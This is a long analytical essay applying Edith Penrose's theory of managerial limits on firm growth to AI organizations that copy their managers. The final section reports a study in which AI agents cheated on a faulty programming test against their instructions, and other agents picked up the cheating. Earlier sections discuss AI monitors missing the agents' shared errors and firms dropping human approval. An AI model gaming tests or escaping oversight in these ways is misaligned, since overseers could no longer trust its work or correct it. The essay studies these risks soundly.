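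Sending managers abroad does not add to the number a company has. Tan and Mahoney measured growth only in the American industry. A parent may therefore have kept up its growth there by growing more slowly at home, unless the managers it sent had time to spare. A company that could copy its managers would avoid this slowdown, because the originals would stay where they were.

### Top teams that have worked together

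Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte (2012), in *Managerial services and complexity in a firm's expansion process*, looked at the parent company as a whole. They followed 91 large German companies between 1985 and 2007 and recorded 5,848 expansion steps, counting one each time a company bought or founded a subsidiary in which it held at least half the shares. They measured growth as the number of steps a company took in three years, divided by the number of subsidiaries it had at the start. They compared this with what had happened on the company's management board in the previous three years.

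Shared experience was measured as the number of years two board members had served together, averaged across every possible pair. The average was about three and a half years. An extra year was associated with about 9% more expansion steps in the next period, so a company that would have added 17 subsidiaries for every 100 it had would add between 18 and 19. Growth in board size was also associated with faster expansion later, with about 4% more steps when a board grew by a fifth, such as from five people to six.

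These two results conflict when a company appoints a new board member. Five members who have served together for three and a half years form ten pairs. A newcomer adds five pairs with no shared experience, which lowers the average across all pairs to about two years and four months. By the study's estimates, this loss of shared experience reduces later growth by about 9%, more than the extra member raises it. The net effect would be about 6% fewer expansion steps, although the estimates are imprecise enough that it could be zero. This is close to Penrose's claim that a firm can't gain much from a new manager until that person has become part of the team.

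Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte found that the kind of expansion mattered more than the amount. Companies that took many expansion steps in one period took fewer in the next, relative to their size, which looks like a Penrose effect. But the number of steps no longer had a clear effect once the researchers accounted for how unfamiliar the new products and countries were. A single step into an industry unrelated to a company's existing businesses went with about 7% fewer steps in the next period. A shortage of planning time would explain this, since unfamiliar businesses take more planning.

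The study controls for lasting differences between companies, but changes in a company's prospects could still explain the results. A company that plans to expand may enlarge its board first, and a board is more likely to stay together when its company is doing well. About half of the expansion steps were acquisitions, which can bring their own managers, and a subsidiary with 10 employees counted as much as one with 10,000. The results therefore apply to how often boards take expansion steps, and only loosely to organic growth in employment.

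The composition of a top team may matter as well as its time together. In *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth*, Chen, Kang and Butler (2018) studied listed manufacturers in Taiwan. The Penrose effect was more likely where top managers had similar education, types of work experience and time on the team. A larger proportion of functional executives, who run a particular activity such as finance or production, seemed to weaken the effect.

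Six managers who have served together for ten years would score very well on the German measure but badly on the Taiwanese one, because none of them is new. A team may need both enough long-serving members to preserve its ways of working and enough variety among its members to divide up the planning. In Penrose's terms, managers gain team experience by serving together, while a larger or more varied team has more capacity for planning. A company can appoint a finance director in a few months, but it cannot shorten the time the new director needs to gain experience of working with the other managers.

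### Written routines

Firms write down some of their knowledge in manuals, checklists and training courses, and leave much of the rest to habit, though Penrose doubted that a blueprint could capture how managers decide. Tan and Mahoney argue that such routines save managers' time because newcomers need less trial and error to learn their jobs, people disagree less about who does what, and the company can recruit and train more effectively. A parent company can also use its routines as a template in a new country.

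They tested this with the parent's experience at home, measured as the number of years between its founding and its entry into the American industry, which averaged 53. Parents with more experience kept up fast growth better, and this is the firmest of the four results in the table above. If the researchers used natural logarithms, a parent twice as old as another at entry had later growth about 8 points higher for each extra 100 points of early growth.

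Age is only a rough measure of routines. An old company probably also has better-known products, closer ties with suppliers, and more managers who have spent their whole careers there. Some of these could sustain growth without any manual. In Tan and Mahoney's results, younger parents also kept growing after fast growth, but less strongly than older ones. A better test would compare companies of the same age before and after they wrote down their procedures, and measure how much of their managers' time each newcomer then took.

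Routines replace part of personal knowledge and the repetitive part of planning, but not team experience. A manual can list the steps for opening a shop and the questions to ask about a lease, but it helps least with problems the company has not met before. Tan and Mahoney note that routines have tacit parts, so some are hard to transfer. Companies also have to adapt routines to foreign laws and customs, which again takes experienced managers' time.

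### Letting outlet owners manage

In a franchise chain, an independent owner, the franchisee, runs an outlet under the chain's name and by its methods. The franchisee pays a royalty on sales to the franchisor, the company that owns the name. The franchisor provides written routines, and it needs fewer managers of its own because the franchisee hires the staff and deals with daily problems.

Shane's *Hybrid organizational arrangements and their implications for firm growth and survival* (1996) found that new franchisors that relied more on franchising grew faster and were more likely to survive. Tan and Mahoney report a similar result from Thompson's *The Franchise Life Cycle and the Penrose Effect* (1994), in which American firms that franchised grew faster than firms that opened their own outlets. Both studies attribute the difference to managerial limits, which restrict growth through company-run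 outlets more than growth through franchising.

Shane's explanation is partly about incentives. A company that hires a manager can't be sure how able or hardworking that person will be. Someone who buys a franchise has money at stake and keeps the profits, so the company has less need to screen and supervise them. This saves managers time on selection and supervision, whereas Penrose stressed the time that teaching takes.

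Franchisees also bring money. Thompson (1992), in *Company Ownership vs Franchising*, concluded that franchising supplements a chain's finances and is particularly useful for rapid growth. A chain that could borrow freely might therefore grow just as fast with its own outlets. To tell whether chains franchise for money or for managers, researchers would need to see whether chains with plenty of money but few managers still turned to franchising.

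Michael (2026), in *How Franchising Helps Entrepreneurs Scale Faster and Build Market Dominance*, describes a study of more than 1,300 restaurant chains from 1979 to 2019. Larger chains grew faster than smaller ones when they expanded through franchisees, but more slowly when they expanded through their own outlets. Michael thinks a shortage of managers limits how fast large chains can add their own outlets. But Penrose's limit applies to percentage growth at any size, so it does not by itself imply that large chains should grow more slowly. Large chains may also attract franchisees more easily because they are better known.

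Faster growth does not seem to have lowered quality. *Organizational Growth and Competitive Strategy*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, reports that customers of large American fast-food chains rated franchised outlets higher than company-owned ones. Most of the variation in quality was between franchisors rather than between individual outlets. A good format apparently works in outlets run by many different people, so a firm may be able to spread its managers' knowledge without moving the managers.

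Franchising relaxes the limit without removing it. The retail chain with 80 shops and 20 managers to spare can open eight shops of its own a year, because each takes two and a half years of managers' time. Suppose a franchised shop takes only half a year of managers' time, to choose the owner and teach the format, and a tenth of a manager's time each year afterwards for supervision. The chain can then open 40 franchised shops in the first year. Supervising those 40 takes up four managers, so it can open 32 in the second year and about 26 in the third. If it develops no more managers of its own, it can never supervise more than 200 franchised shops.

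In Penrose's terms, much of this growth takes place outside the firm, because the franchisees are separate businesses with their own employees. The franchisor sells more meals or haircuts without enlarging its own administrative organization very much. Franchisees supply the personal knowledge of each outlet and plan its daily work. They need little experience of working as a team with head office, because a contract settles most questions in advance.

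The franchise contract works best where outlets can be nearly alike. Cox and Mason, in *Geographical Pressures To Deviate From Franchise Formats*, describe a tension between a uniform format and local differences in customers, staff and competitors. Each exception a franchisee requests needs a decision from someone who understands the format well enough to know what can change. Someone also has to develop the format before the firm can franchise it. According to *Franchise Network Restructuring Pressures constraints and mechanisms*, firms usually open their own outlets first and turn to franchising once the format has proved successful.

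## The case that copying managers would remove the limit

Expatriates, manuals and franchise contracts each pass on part of what experienced managers know. An AI organization, whose workers and managers are mostly or wholly AI systems, might pass on all of it by copying the managers. A copy is a second running instance of an AI system, with the same weights (the numbers the system learned in training). If the copy also has the original's stored memory, it starts work knowing what the original learned on the job.

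In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes how a firm of this kind might grow. Patel, a podcast host, developed the essay with AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He assumes AI systems will be able to do basically anything a person can. He thinks people focus too much on how clever each system will be and too little on what a firm could do with staff it can copy. He is 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

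Patel builds on Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on why successful companies do not multiply. The economist Robin Hanson had already described an economy of copied workers in *The Age of Em* (2016), where the workers are "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Patel writes that hiring and training badly hold back firms today, which is close to Penrose's starting point, but he does not mention her. Gwern's essay doesn't discuss her either, and Hanson's chapter summaries explain rapid growth without her. But if copying worked as they describe, it would undermine each of her main premises.

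### Experience that a firm can multiply

Penrose's first premise is that a firm cannot hire managers who already have experience in it, because nobody outside the firm knows it well enough. Patel imagines Google running a million AI engineers as good as Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of its best-known engineers, with the same judgment and tacit knowledge. Google would buy computing power to run more copies, so unlike Penrose's firm, it could buy more of its managers' time.

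If a copy of a manager remembers ten years of the firm's decisions and can plan as well as the original, it makes no practical difference to the firm that the copy started running only this morning. The copy might not count as an experienced manager by Penrose's definition, because it has not itself worked in the firm.

Copying would let a firm multiply the knowledge it already had, but Penrose would still be right that a firm cannot simply buy knowledge gained through experience from outside. Patel expects that General Motors could clone engineers as skilled as Tesla's, but could not get Tesla's self-driving software or driving records without stealing them.

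The same computing power could supply managers or ordinary staff. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models an economy in which "workers" solve routine problems and more knowledgeable "solvers" handle the exceptions. Computing power can mimic either group, depending on how advanced the AI is. The paper is about how firms organize themselves rather than how fast they grow, but its solvers do much of what Penrose's experienced managers do.

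Penrose's second premise is that existing managers have to teach newcomers, because no "blueprint" can capture how managers decide. An AI manager's weights and memory would come close to such a blueprint. A technician could copy the files without understanding them, and nobody would have to put the manager's tacit knowledge into words.

The firm would still have to train the first manager. Hanson points out that a firm spends less on training per worker when it trains one worker and then makes many copies. If training an AI manager takes half a year of an experienced manager's time, that is about one day per copy if the firm makes 182 copies, and less than four and a half hours per copy if it makes 1,000. Training could therefore be as slow as it is for people and still take very little of managers' time per newcomer.

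Hanson also expects firms to make temporary copies, called "spurs", which start work in the morning and end or retire by the close of the day. A manager with 20 proposals to read could make 20 spurs, each with the manager's full memory, and have all 20 opinions by evening. The firm would get 20 days of managerial services in one day without permanently adding a manager. Hanson thinks spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the firm would lose the chance to learn from their work.

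### Copying a team

Penrose's third premise is that managers become a team only by working together. Adding five newcomers to a team of ten creates 60 pairs of strangers. If a firm instead copies all ten managers with their memories, every pair in the second team remembers working together. The two teams could also work with each other fairly easily. The first team's finance director would already know how the second team's head of production thinks, because both remember the same meetings.

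Patel proposes copying small teams that have already succeeded, such as the early staff of SpaceX, and assigning the copies to a thousand projects at once. Hanson also expects that firms would usually copy whole teams. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, on the blog Bet On It, Hanson adds that workers copied in large teams would keep most of their familiar friends and surroundings.

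However, copied teams would begin to differ as soon as they started work. Hanson expects them to develop distinct cultures quickly. After a year, each team would have customers and projects that the other knew nothing about, and a manager who needed to work with both teams would have to learn about the unfamiliar ones.

Patel's answer is that a central AI would regularly merge what all its copies had learned, then send out new copies that knew all of it. It might take in their knowledge by reading summaries, exchanging the internal representations that AI systems compute with, or editing its own weights. A thousand copies working for a month would bring back about 83 years of experience in total, although much of it would overlap.

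Merging is a larger assumption than copying. Any computer can duplicate a file, but Patel gives only a brief outline of how to combine what thousands of copies have each learned without losing anything. Without merging, a firm could still create new teams that were experienced on their first day, but it would then have to coordinate them as they learned different things.

### Copying the people who approve plans

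Penrose's managers also have to know and approve the firm's plans. Patel suggests copying the chief executive. Google's Sundar Pichai cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. They could set the strategy for every product, check every change to the company's code and conduct its negotiations. Pichai would not have to read each plan, because the copies would judge it as he would.

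If training took no time, the retail chain with 80 shops could use its 20 spare managers to plan 20 new shops a year, at one manager-year each, instead of eight. It would grow by 25% instead of 10%. If it could also make 80 copies to work on planning, it could plan 100 shops and more than double in size within the year. It would then need 100 more copies to run the new shops.

The second step assumes that the planners can work separately. Patel thinks they could because copies of one leader share the same aims and the same picture of the business, so their plans should seldom conflict. He would give more computing power to decisions that have to be made centrally. He thinks it could be worthwhile for Google to spend $100 billion a year on its central AI, which could simulate several years of a market's development before the company committed to an acquisition.

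### Why good firms do not multiply

If a firm could easily reproduce its best teams, we might expect well-run firms to take over one industry after another. Gwern observes that they do not, even though some firms remain much more efficient than others for a long time. Evolution requires replication, variation, and selection. Companies vary, and bankruptcy removes some of the worst, but companies cannot replicate. When a large company spins off a division, the new company may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful. Gwern attributes this to companies being made of people, with no "corporate DNA" to copy.

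Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, made a similar point in his 2007 essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He argued that much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and that chief executives "cannot divide themselves by fission". Suppose a firm is 10% more efficient than its competitors, and every firm passes on a fifth of its advantage to the firms it founds. The first generation would be 2% more efficient than competitors and the second only 0.4%. If firms could pass on the whole advantage, every generation would be 10% more efficient, and any further improvement would add to that.

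Gwern's missing DNA is much like Penrose's missing blueprint, but Gwern concludes from it that good companies cannot take over the economy by copying themselves. He suggests this may change as companies gradually turn into software, which they can copy exactly. Their efficiency might then improve much faster than it has so far.

The history of firms supports this argument less than it seems to. In the simulation by Knudsen and his co-authors, efficient firms also failed to take over, but only because producing more would have lowered their prices. Gwern himself quotes the economist Herbert Simon's view that organizations may grow mainly by chance, with little connection to efficiency. If so, something other than an inability to replicate may hold good firms back. Franchise chains also replicate a business quite well using ordinary people, although they do it best where every outlet is nearly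 the same.

### The mentoring model with copying

The mentoring model shows how large the change could be. With human managers spending a fifth of their time on mentoring (s) and each newcomer needing half a manager-year (τ), the maximum growth rate, s/τ, was 40% a year. If each copy takes one day of a manager's time, perhaps to brief it and check its first decisions, τ falls to 1/365 of a year. The maximum becomes

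0.2 × 365 = 73,

or 7,300% a year. The number of experienced managers could double every three and a half days. A firm that started with 100 of them could have a million in about six and a half weeks.

Copying could also shorten the delay before newcomers can mentor others. A copy with the original's memory should be able to mentor almost immediately, since it knows whatever the original knew about training managers. A copy with only the original's weights might have to spend some time in the job first. The table uses the model's equation with this delay included.

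| Mentoring time per newcomer | Delay before newcomers can mentor | Maximum growth rate (per year) | Time for managers to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | None | 0.4 | 21 months |
| Half a year | One year | 0.3 | 28 months |
| One day | One year | 3.1 | 11 to 12 weeks |
| One day | One week | 36 | 1 week |
| One day | None | 73 | 3.5 days |

A one-year delay reduces the maximum from 73 to about 3.1, so the delay matters far more when mentoring is quick. The firm could still have about 23 times as many managers after a year. Few firms could find enough customers to grow that fast, so in every row where mentoring takes one day, something else would almost certainly limit the firm's growth first.

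Copying would have a similar effect on the economists' cost curve. If mentoring were the only cost of speed, cutting τ from half a year to a day would divide the number a by about 33,000. In the earlier example, a would fall from 10 to 0.0003, far below 6, the value at which the cost stopped restraining growth.

### What would limit growth instead

Suppose a firm needs managers, computing capacity, money and customers in fixed proportions, so it can grow only as fast as the slowest-growing of them. Suppose also that its computing capacity can grow by 100% a year, the money available to it by 80%, its customers by 50% and its human managers by only 40%. Managers then limit the firm's growth to 40% a year. If the firm could copy managers as needed, it could grow by 50% a year, and customers would become the limit.

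Copying raises this firm's growth from 40% to 50%, even though the maximum set by its managers has risen to 7,300%. Cutting mentoring time from 0.5 to 0.4 manager-years would have been enough to reach 50%, so the further cut to one day does not help the firm. A firm whose customers grow by only 10% a year would not grow any faster with copied managers. Firms with plenty of money and eager customers but not enough managers would gain the most. These are the few firms that Penrose's defenders say her limit affects.

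In the example from Marris's model, copying managers could raise a company's growth from 6% a year to at most 9%, because the company would still have to pay for new capital out of its profit. It could grow faster than that only if AI managers also made it more profitable or persuaded investors to provide more money.

Patel expects computing power to be the limit for most of the work in his scenario. AI managers also run on computers, so their number cannot grow faster than the supply of computing power for long. A firm that runs its managers on 1% of its computers could double their number six times in about three weeks by taking capacity away from other work. The managers would then occupy 64% of its computers, and doubling them again would depend on how quickly the firm could buy more chips and connect them to a power supply.

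Hanson thinks the limit would be how quickly factories can reproduce themselves. In his economy, factories can make workers as fast as they make machines, because a worker is a computer running an em. He estimates that the economy could double every few weeks, based partly on how long today's factories would take to produce their own mass in goods, and partly on how growth has sped up over history. Doubling every four weeks is a growth rate of about 9 a year. This is about an eighth of the maximum of 73 in the mentoring model, so managers would not be the limit even in Hanson's economy.

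Caplan agrees with Hanson that copying productive teams would help good firms displace bad ones. But he expects economic growth to rise by only a few percentage points a year, and doesn't think the economy would double every month. Growth also depends on everything else the economy needs, so economists who agree about copied teams can still make very different growth forecasts.

### Faster growth, size and intelligence

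A firm that can grow faster does not necessarily end up larger. If rising costs limit firms to 10,000 staff, a firm with 100 staff that doubled every three and a half days would reach the limit and stop growing in a little over three weeks. At 20% a year, it would take about 25 years to reach the same size.

Patel does expect AI firms to be larger than today's, but for a separate reason. He uses the economist Ronald Coase's theory that a firm does work itself when that is cheaper than buying it on the market. If copies can communicate almost perfectly, work inside the firm becomes cheaper, so the firm should take on more of it. Even so, he does not think one company must take over the economy. Following Gwern, he argues that a firm's internal plans need the outside check of profits and losses. A company that grew too large could become very good at meeting its own targets while its customers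 wanted something else.

Small firms could lose some of Penrose's "interstices", the gaps that large firms cannot expand fast enough to fill. A large firm that could copy a management team for each new market would leave fewer gaps, mostly where small firms had knowledge or data that the large firm could not get.

Copying does not make managers more intelligent. If a manager misjudges foreign markets, the copies will too. Patel thinks AI firms would improve quickly because millions of copies would have more ideas and share them easily, but that is a claim about invention. The 7,300% figure in the mentoring model requires only that each copy be as good as the original.

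Hanson's economy grows very fast even though its workers' minds hardly improve. He assumes people understand brains too poorly to redesign an em beyond a few small adjustments. Growth comes mainly from building more computers and running more ems on them, so it depends less on innovation than growth does today. He also thinks it quite unlikely that AI software would suddenly become far more capable in one place and take over the world.

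## The case that a limit would remain

A firm that copies its managers copies only what they know at the time. That is enough to open more shops like the ones it already has, but expansion often takes a firm into work that is new to its managers. Its plans also still depend on customers, regulators and the people it works for, who won't act faster just because the firm has more managers. Copying might therefore replace Penrose's limit with a looser one.

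### Knowledge that nobody has yet

If the retail chain with 80 shops decides to open in Brazil, where none of its managers has worked, a thousand copies of its best manager will know nothing about Brazilian customers, landlords or suppliers. Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte found that human managers in German companies also have difficulty with such expansions.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good only at what they can practise. For most kinds of work, the written record contains descriptions and advice, but not the work itself. A model trained on advice about a board game learns to write convincing advice, not to win. Programming is an exception because the text is the work. Reed asks whether AI companies could reach superintelligence by automating their own research, but the argument applies equally to managers.

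An AI organization might try to practise in a simulated Brazil instead. Reed doubts this would work, because customers reveal what they want only by buying or not buying, and no simulator can contain choices that nobody has made yet. The managers might get better at the simulation without getting better at running the business. Reed calls this part of the argument speculative.

But only one copy has to learn. The chain could send one AI manager to run a shop in Brazil for a year and then make a thousand copies of that manager. A human firm with ten managers who knew Brazil, growing at the 40% maximum from the mentoring model, would take about eleven and a half years to reach a thousand. Other copies could spend the same year in Japan, Kenya and Poland. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can also codify local knowledge that used to be tacit, which makes it easier to run distant operations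 from the centre.

This answers most of the objection. But one manager in one shop can't find out how competitors will react to a thousand shops, or whether suppliers can fill orders of that size. The chain may have to learn at 10 shops, then at 100, and then at 1,000. If each stage took a year, it would get from one shop to 1,000 in three years, and extra copies would not shorten that. It would still grow by 900% a year, so the limit would matter only if the chain could find customers and money even faster.

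### A thousand copies of one manager

A firm needs people who are good at different things. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, illustrate this with a firm that needs both coding and writing. Its coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and its writers the reverse. The firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which is low if either average is low. A firm with only coders has a competence of 1.8, and copying a coder a thousand times would not raise it. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5.

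Imas and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, distinguish competence from coordination, which is how well agents work together as their number grows. In their example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1,

where c is the workers' average ability to coordinate. The best size is 6 if c is 0.75, about 16 if it is 0.9, and 174 if it is 0.99. More competent workers produce more at every size but don't change the best size. The numbers are invented, but they show why a supply of brilliant copies might not produce a large firm. Imas and colleagues think today's AI agents are still fairly poor at coordinating.

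Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two managers review every plan and each misses one bad plan in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad plan in 100 gets past both. With two identical copies reading the same documents, nearly one in ten would get past both, so the second review would catch almost nothing that the first missed.

Using different AI models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to err together, especially if they are large or come from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that even models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. If the two reviewers' mistakes had a correlation of 0.4, both would miss about one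 bad plan in 22.

Variety helps more on some tasks than on others. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared the scores of three models on several problems. On a route-planning problem, the correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.50, so the models tended to do badly together. On a molecule-design problem, they ranged from −0.45 to −0.20, so one model often did well where another did badly.

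The best answer to these objections is to copy a whole team, which preserves its mix of skills and its division of work. Copies may also eventually coordinate better than people. Imas and his co-authors point out that copies of one model can pass on all their work so far without summarizing it, and can pursue the same objective. They consider it an open empirical question whether AI will raise c above 1, at which point a larger firm would always produce more per worker.

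Copying a team doesn't remove its blind spots, and someone still has to divide the work among a thousand identical teams. But poor coordination in this model limits a firm's size rather than its growth rate. Coordination would slow growth in Penrose's sense only if the firm needed time to work out new roles and shared records at each stage of expansion. Even if that took a month each time the firm doubled, it could grow 4,096-fold in a year.

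Their example also shows how human managers could remain scarce. Without AI, specialists earn 4.15 times the cost of running one AI copy, and human coordinators earn 2.41 times that cost. When AI becomes better than everyone at coding and writing but coordinates only as well as the average person, specialists' earnings fall to 0.39 times that cost and coordinators' to 0.48, so coordinators now earn more than specialists.

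### Results that take time

Some results would take just as long however many AI managers a company had. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

A delay does not necessarily reduce the growth rate. If a drug company starts 50% more trials each year and every trial takes three years, it also gets 50% more results each year, after a three-year lag. Growth slows when each expansion has to wait for the result of the last one. A company that can double in size only after a successful three-year trial grows by about 26% a year. With one-year trials, it could grow by 100% a year.

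This is a managerial limit only if another experienced manager would shorten the wait. A company might spend a year preparing an application for a new factory and then wait six months for the regulator's decision. The year of preparation is a managerial limit, and copying might reduce it to a few days. The six-month wait belongs with the limits set by demand and finance, because even perfect managers could not shorten it. Copying would therefore cut the whole process from 18 months to about six.

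The wait also slows how managers gain experience. A manager who approves a power station may not find out for ten years whether the decision was good, and a thousand copies of that manager would have to wait just as long. In the mentoring model, this wait works like the delay L before newcomers can teach others. It is the one case where slow results limit the supply of experienced managers.

An AI organization could respond by trying many things at once. A software company can test a thousand versions of a page on its customers in a day, but a power station builder can't afford to build a thousand experimental stations. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel accepts that the market's check on a firm is slower than the firm's own planning. People can also redesign the slow process. Kapoor and his co-authors ask, for example, what prevents companies from doing more drug testing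 on computers.

### The people who have to approve plans

Penrose's managers had to know and approve the firm's plans. An AI manager could know and approve another AI manager's plans, but the firm's owners are people, and so are the officials and customers who hold it responsible.

*The Consensus Bottleneck*, an essay on why companies will take longer to automate than programming, argues that much of the work in a large company is reaching agreement. People with a stake in a decision meet, explain their circumstances and settle what to do, so code that takes a day to write may take months to release. Even if AI wrote all the company's software, people would still have to decide what the software should do, because the company exists to serve its owners and customers.

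The law can also require a person to answer for what an organization does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that AI agents already act too fast and too often for the person legally responsible to control them, and that the problem becomes acute when a few people are responsible for many agents. Oversight is hardest to scale up for tasks that are easy to do but hard to check.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people's capacity to check AI's work will become the main limit on economic growth. Someone who understands the work well enough to judge one agent may still not have time to judge a hundred. A firm can't copy the person who does the checking, so that person's time limits how fast the firm can grow, as managers' time does in Penrose's theory.

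### How fast the human layer lets an organization grow

A simple equation shows how much this matters. Let H be the number of human overseers, the people who must understand and approve what the organization does, and let q be output per overseer. Total output is then

Y = H × q,

and, with continuously compounded rates, its growth rate is the sum of the other two:

growth of Y = growth of H + growth of q.

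A firm's output can grow faster than its number of human overseers only while output per overseer keeps rising. If the number of overseers grows by 10% a year and output per overseer by 30%, output grows by about 40% a year. If output per overseer then stops rising, output can grow by only 10% a year, no matter how many AI managers the firm can make.

Overseers need experience of the firm to judge its plans, so the mentoring model applies to them too. In the earlier example, that model gave a maximum growth rate of 40% a year. AI could also make overseers harder to train. Catalini and colleagues point out that people learn to judge work partly by doing it, and that AI is taking over the routine tasks on which juniors used to learn. If this doubled the mentoring time, the maximum would fall to 20%.

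Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, offers a reason why output per overseer might stop rising. Each worker a manager supervises takes up a share of the manager's time. AI can reduce the routine part of this, but some important decisions still need the manager's attention, because nobody can cheaply try out the alternatives first. In outline, the share of time per worker is

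f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + K),

where c₀ is the share without AI, K measures how much AI helps, and f is the part that AI can't reduce. As K increases, the number of workers one manager can supervise approaches 1/f.

The same equation can describe a person supervising AI agents. The table shows what happens if each agent takes 10% of the person's time at first, and that share has either a minimum of 0.5% or no minimum.

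| How much AI helps (K) | Agents per overseer, minimum of 0.5% | Agents per overseer, no minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 10 | 73 | 110 |
| 100 | 168 | 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 196 | 10,010 |

With the minimum, no overseer can ever supervise more than 200 agents. If it took ten years to get from 10 agents to nearly 200, the increase would add about 30 percentage points to the organization's annual growth during those years and almost nothing afterwards.

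Farach assumes the minimum rather than measuring it. The model is about people managing people, and Farach says that applying it to AI agents would need a separate test. The model also limits the number of agents per overseer, whereas the growth equation depends on output. An overseer who used to approve each lease could approve a plan for a whole city of shops, so output per overseer might keep rising even if the number of agents per overseer stayed at 200. It is unclear whether the overseer would still understand what was in the plan.

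### Raising output per overseer

Overseers can approve more work by checking less of it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers supervising AI agents settled for checks that seemed good enough. They read the agent's plan instead of following its work, took test results as a sign that the code was correct, and skimmed the rest. The study describes these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because people often don't have time to check everything.

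An overseer who spends half as long on each decision can approve twice as many, so q doubles. But some of the extra output may be worthless or harmful. Catalini and his co-authors expect competition to push firms into using work that nobody has properly checked, and in their model unchecked work doesn't count as productive. By their measure, the organization would not have grown beyond what its human overseers can check. Penrose would probably have agreed, since these overseers approve plans without knowing much about them.

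AI systems could do some of the checking. If they cleared 95% of decisions and sent the rest to people, each overseer could cover 20 times as many. To keep raising output per overseer by 30% a year after that, the organization would have to cut the share of decisions people see by about a quarter every year. Mistakes an AI checker shares with the AI manager would never reach a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that finding a problem doesn't prevent it.

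The owners could also stop insisting on approval. *The Consensus Bottleneck* argues that large existing firms are unlikely to do so, because many people in them can block a decision. It predicts that new firms will take over much of their business by needing less agreement, for example by giving individual managers more power to decide or sending AI agents to meetings in their place. If an organization let AI managers approve everything, human oversight would no longer limit its growth, and only its other limits would remain.

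This is the strongest reply to the argument about people, but Patel acknowledges a drawback. Human shareholders would know almost nothing about the firm while its AI managers would know everything, so they would find it harder to tell whether the managers were serving them. The human layer therefore limits growth only as long as owners, customers or the law require people to understand what the organization does. That requirement is partly a choice, whereas Penrose thought a human firm could not avoid its limit.

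### Human and organizational change

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on "the speed of human and organizational change" than on AI's abilities. They reject the view that superintelligence will remove all such obstacles, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies and to some of the industry's strongest critics. They also reject the opposite approach of treating today's professions and rules as fixed and trying to make AI fit them.

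Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that AI is a "normal" technology, as electricity and the internet are. The 2026 essay announces a research organization to study the obstacles and presents the claim about pace as one of the founders' starting assumptions, not a finding.

The claim is about society as a whole, so it could be true even if a few AI organizations grew very fast. A new firm run by AI has no old departments to reorganize and could take customers from firms that have them. Its growth would still depend on changes outside the firm, such as hospitals learning to use its products, but those changes limit demand. Only slow change among the firm's own overseers resembles the Penrose effect.

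Kapoor and his co-authors treat an obstacle as the starting point of analysis, because institutions can change. A regulator that approved a whole class of decisions in advance, instead of each one separately, would raise output per overseer even if AI did not improve. An AI organization's growth rate would then depend partly on how quickly people revised the rules about what they need to approve.

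Copying affects each of Penrose's three components differently:

| Component | What a firm can copy | What managers must relearn | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal knowledge | Everything the original manager remembers about the firm | New products and places, and anything that has changed since the copying | Overseers' own knowledge of the firm, which they need to judge its plans |
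| Team experience | The habits and division of work of a team copied whole | How to work with other teams once their experiences differ | Agreement among owners, overseers and other people with a say |
| Planning work | Planning methods, and extra managers to work on separate plans | Which plans succeed, once customers and regulators have responded | Approval of the decisions that people keep for themselves |

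## What AI agents and AI companies show so far

AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, provide some early evidence on copying. In 2026 researchers tested how well agents pass on what they have learned and how well they work in groups. The AI company Anthropic also published figures on how much of its own work AI leads.

### Passing experience to another instance

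In one narrow sense, a company can already copy an agent's experience exactly. An agent's weights usually stay the same while it works, so what it learns on a job is in the text of its conversation, which includes its instructions, its actions and their results. If the company gives that text to a second instance of the same model, the second instance has the same knowledge as the first. But the length of a conversation is limited, and ten years of a manager's decisions would probably not fit. An agent that works past that limit has to write notes, and a new instance then gets only the notes.

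An AI agent's experience can make a large difference while it is still in the conversation. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes tasks that depended on something an agent could learn from an earlier task. Agents with valid experience of the earlier task succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 3% to 10% for agents that had not done it.

When the agents' experience was out of date, they did much worse. Their success rate fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten, because agents that had used a tool more often relied more on what they remembered. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files that agents wrote for later sessions recorded details of the old version. A firm that copied its most experienced manager just after its suppliers changed their terms could copy a lot of obsolete knowledge.

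Notes also leave things out, which can include bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Some agents saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. When these agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

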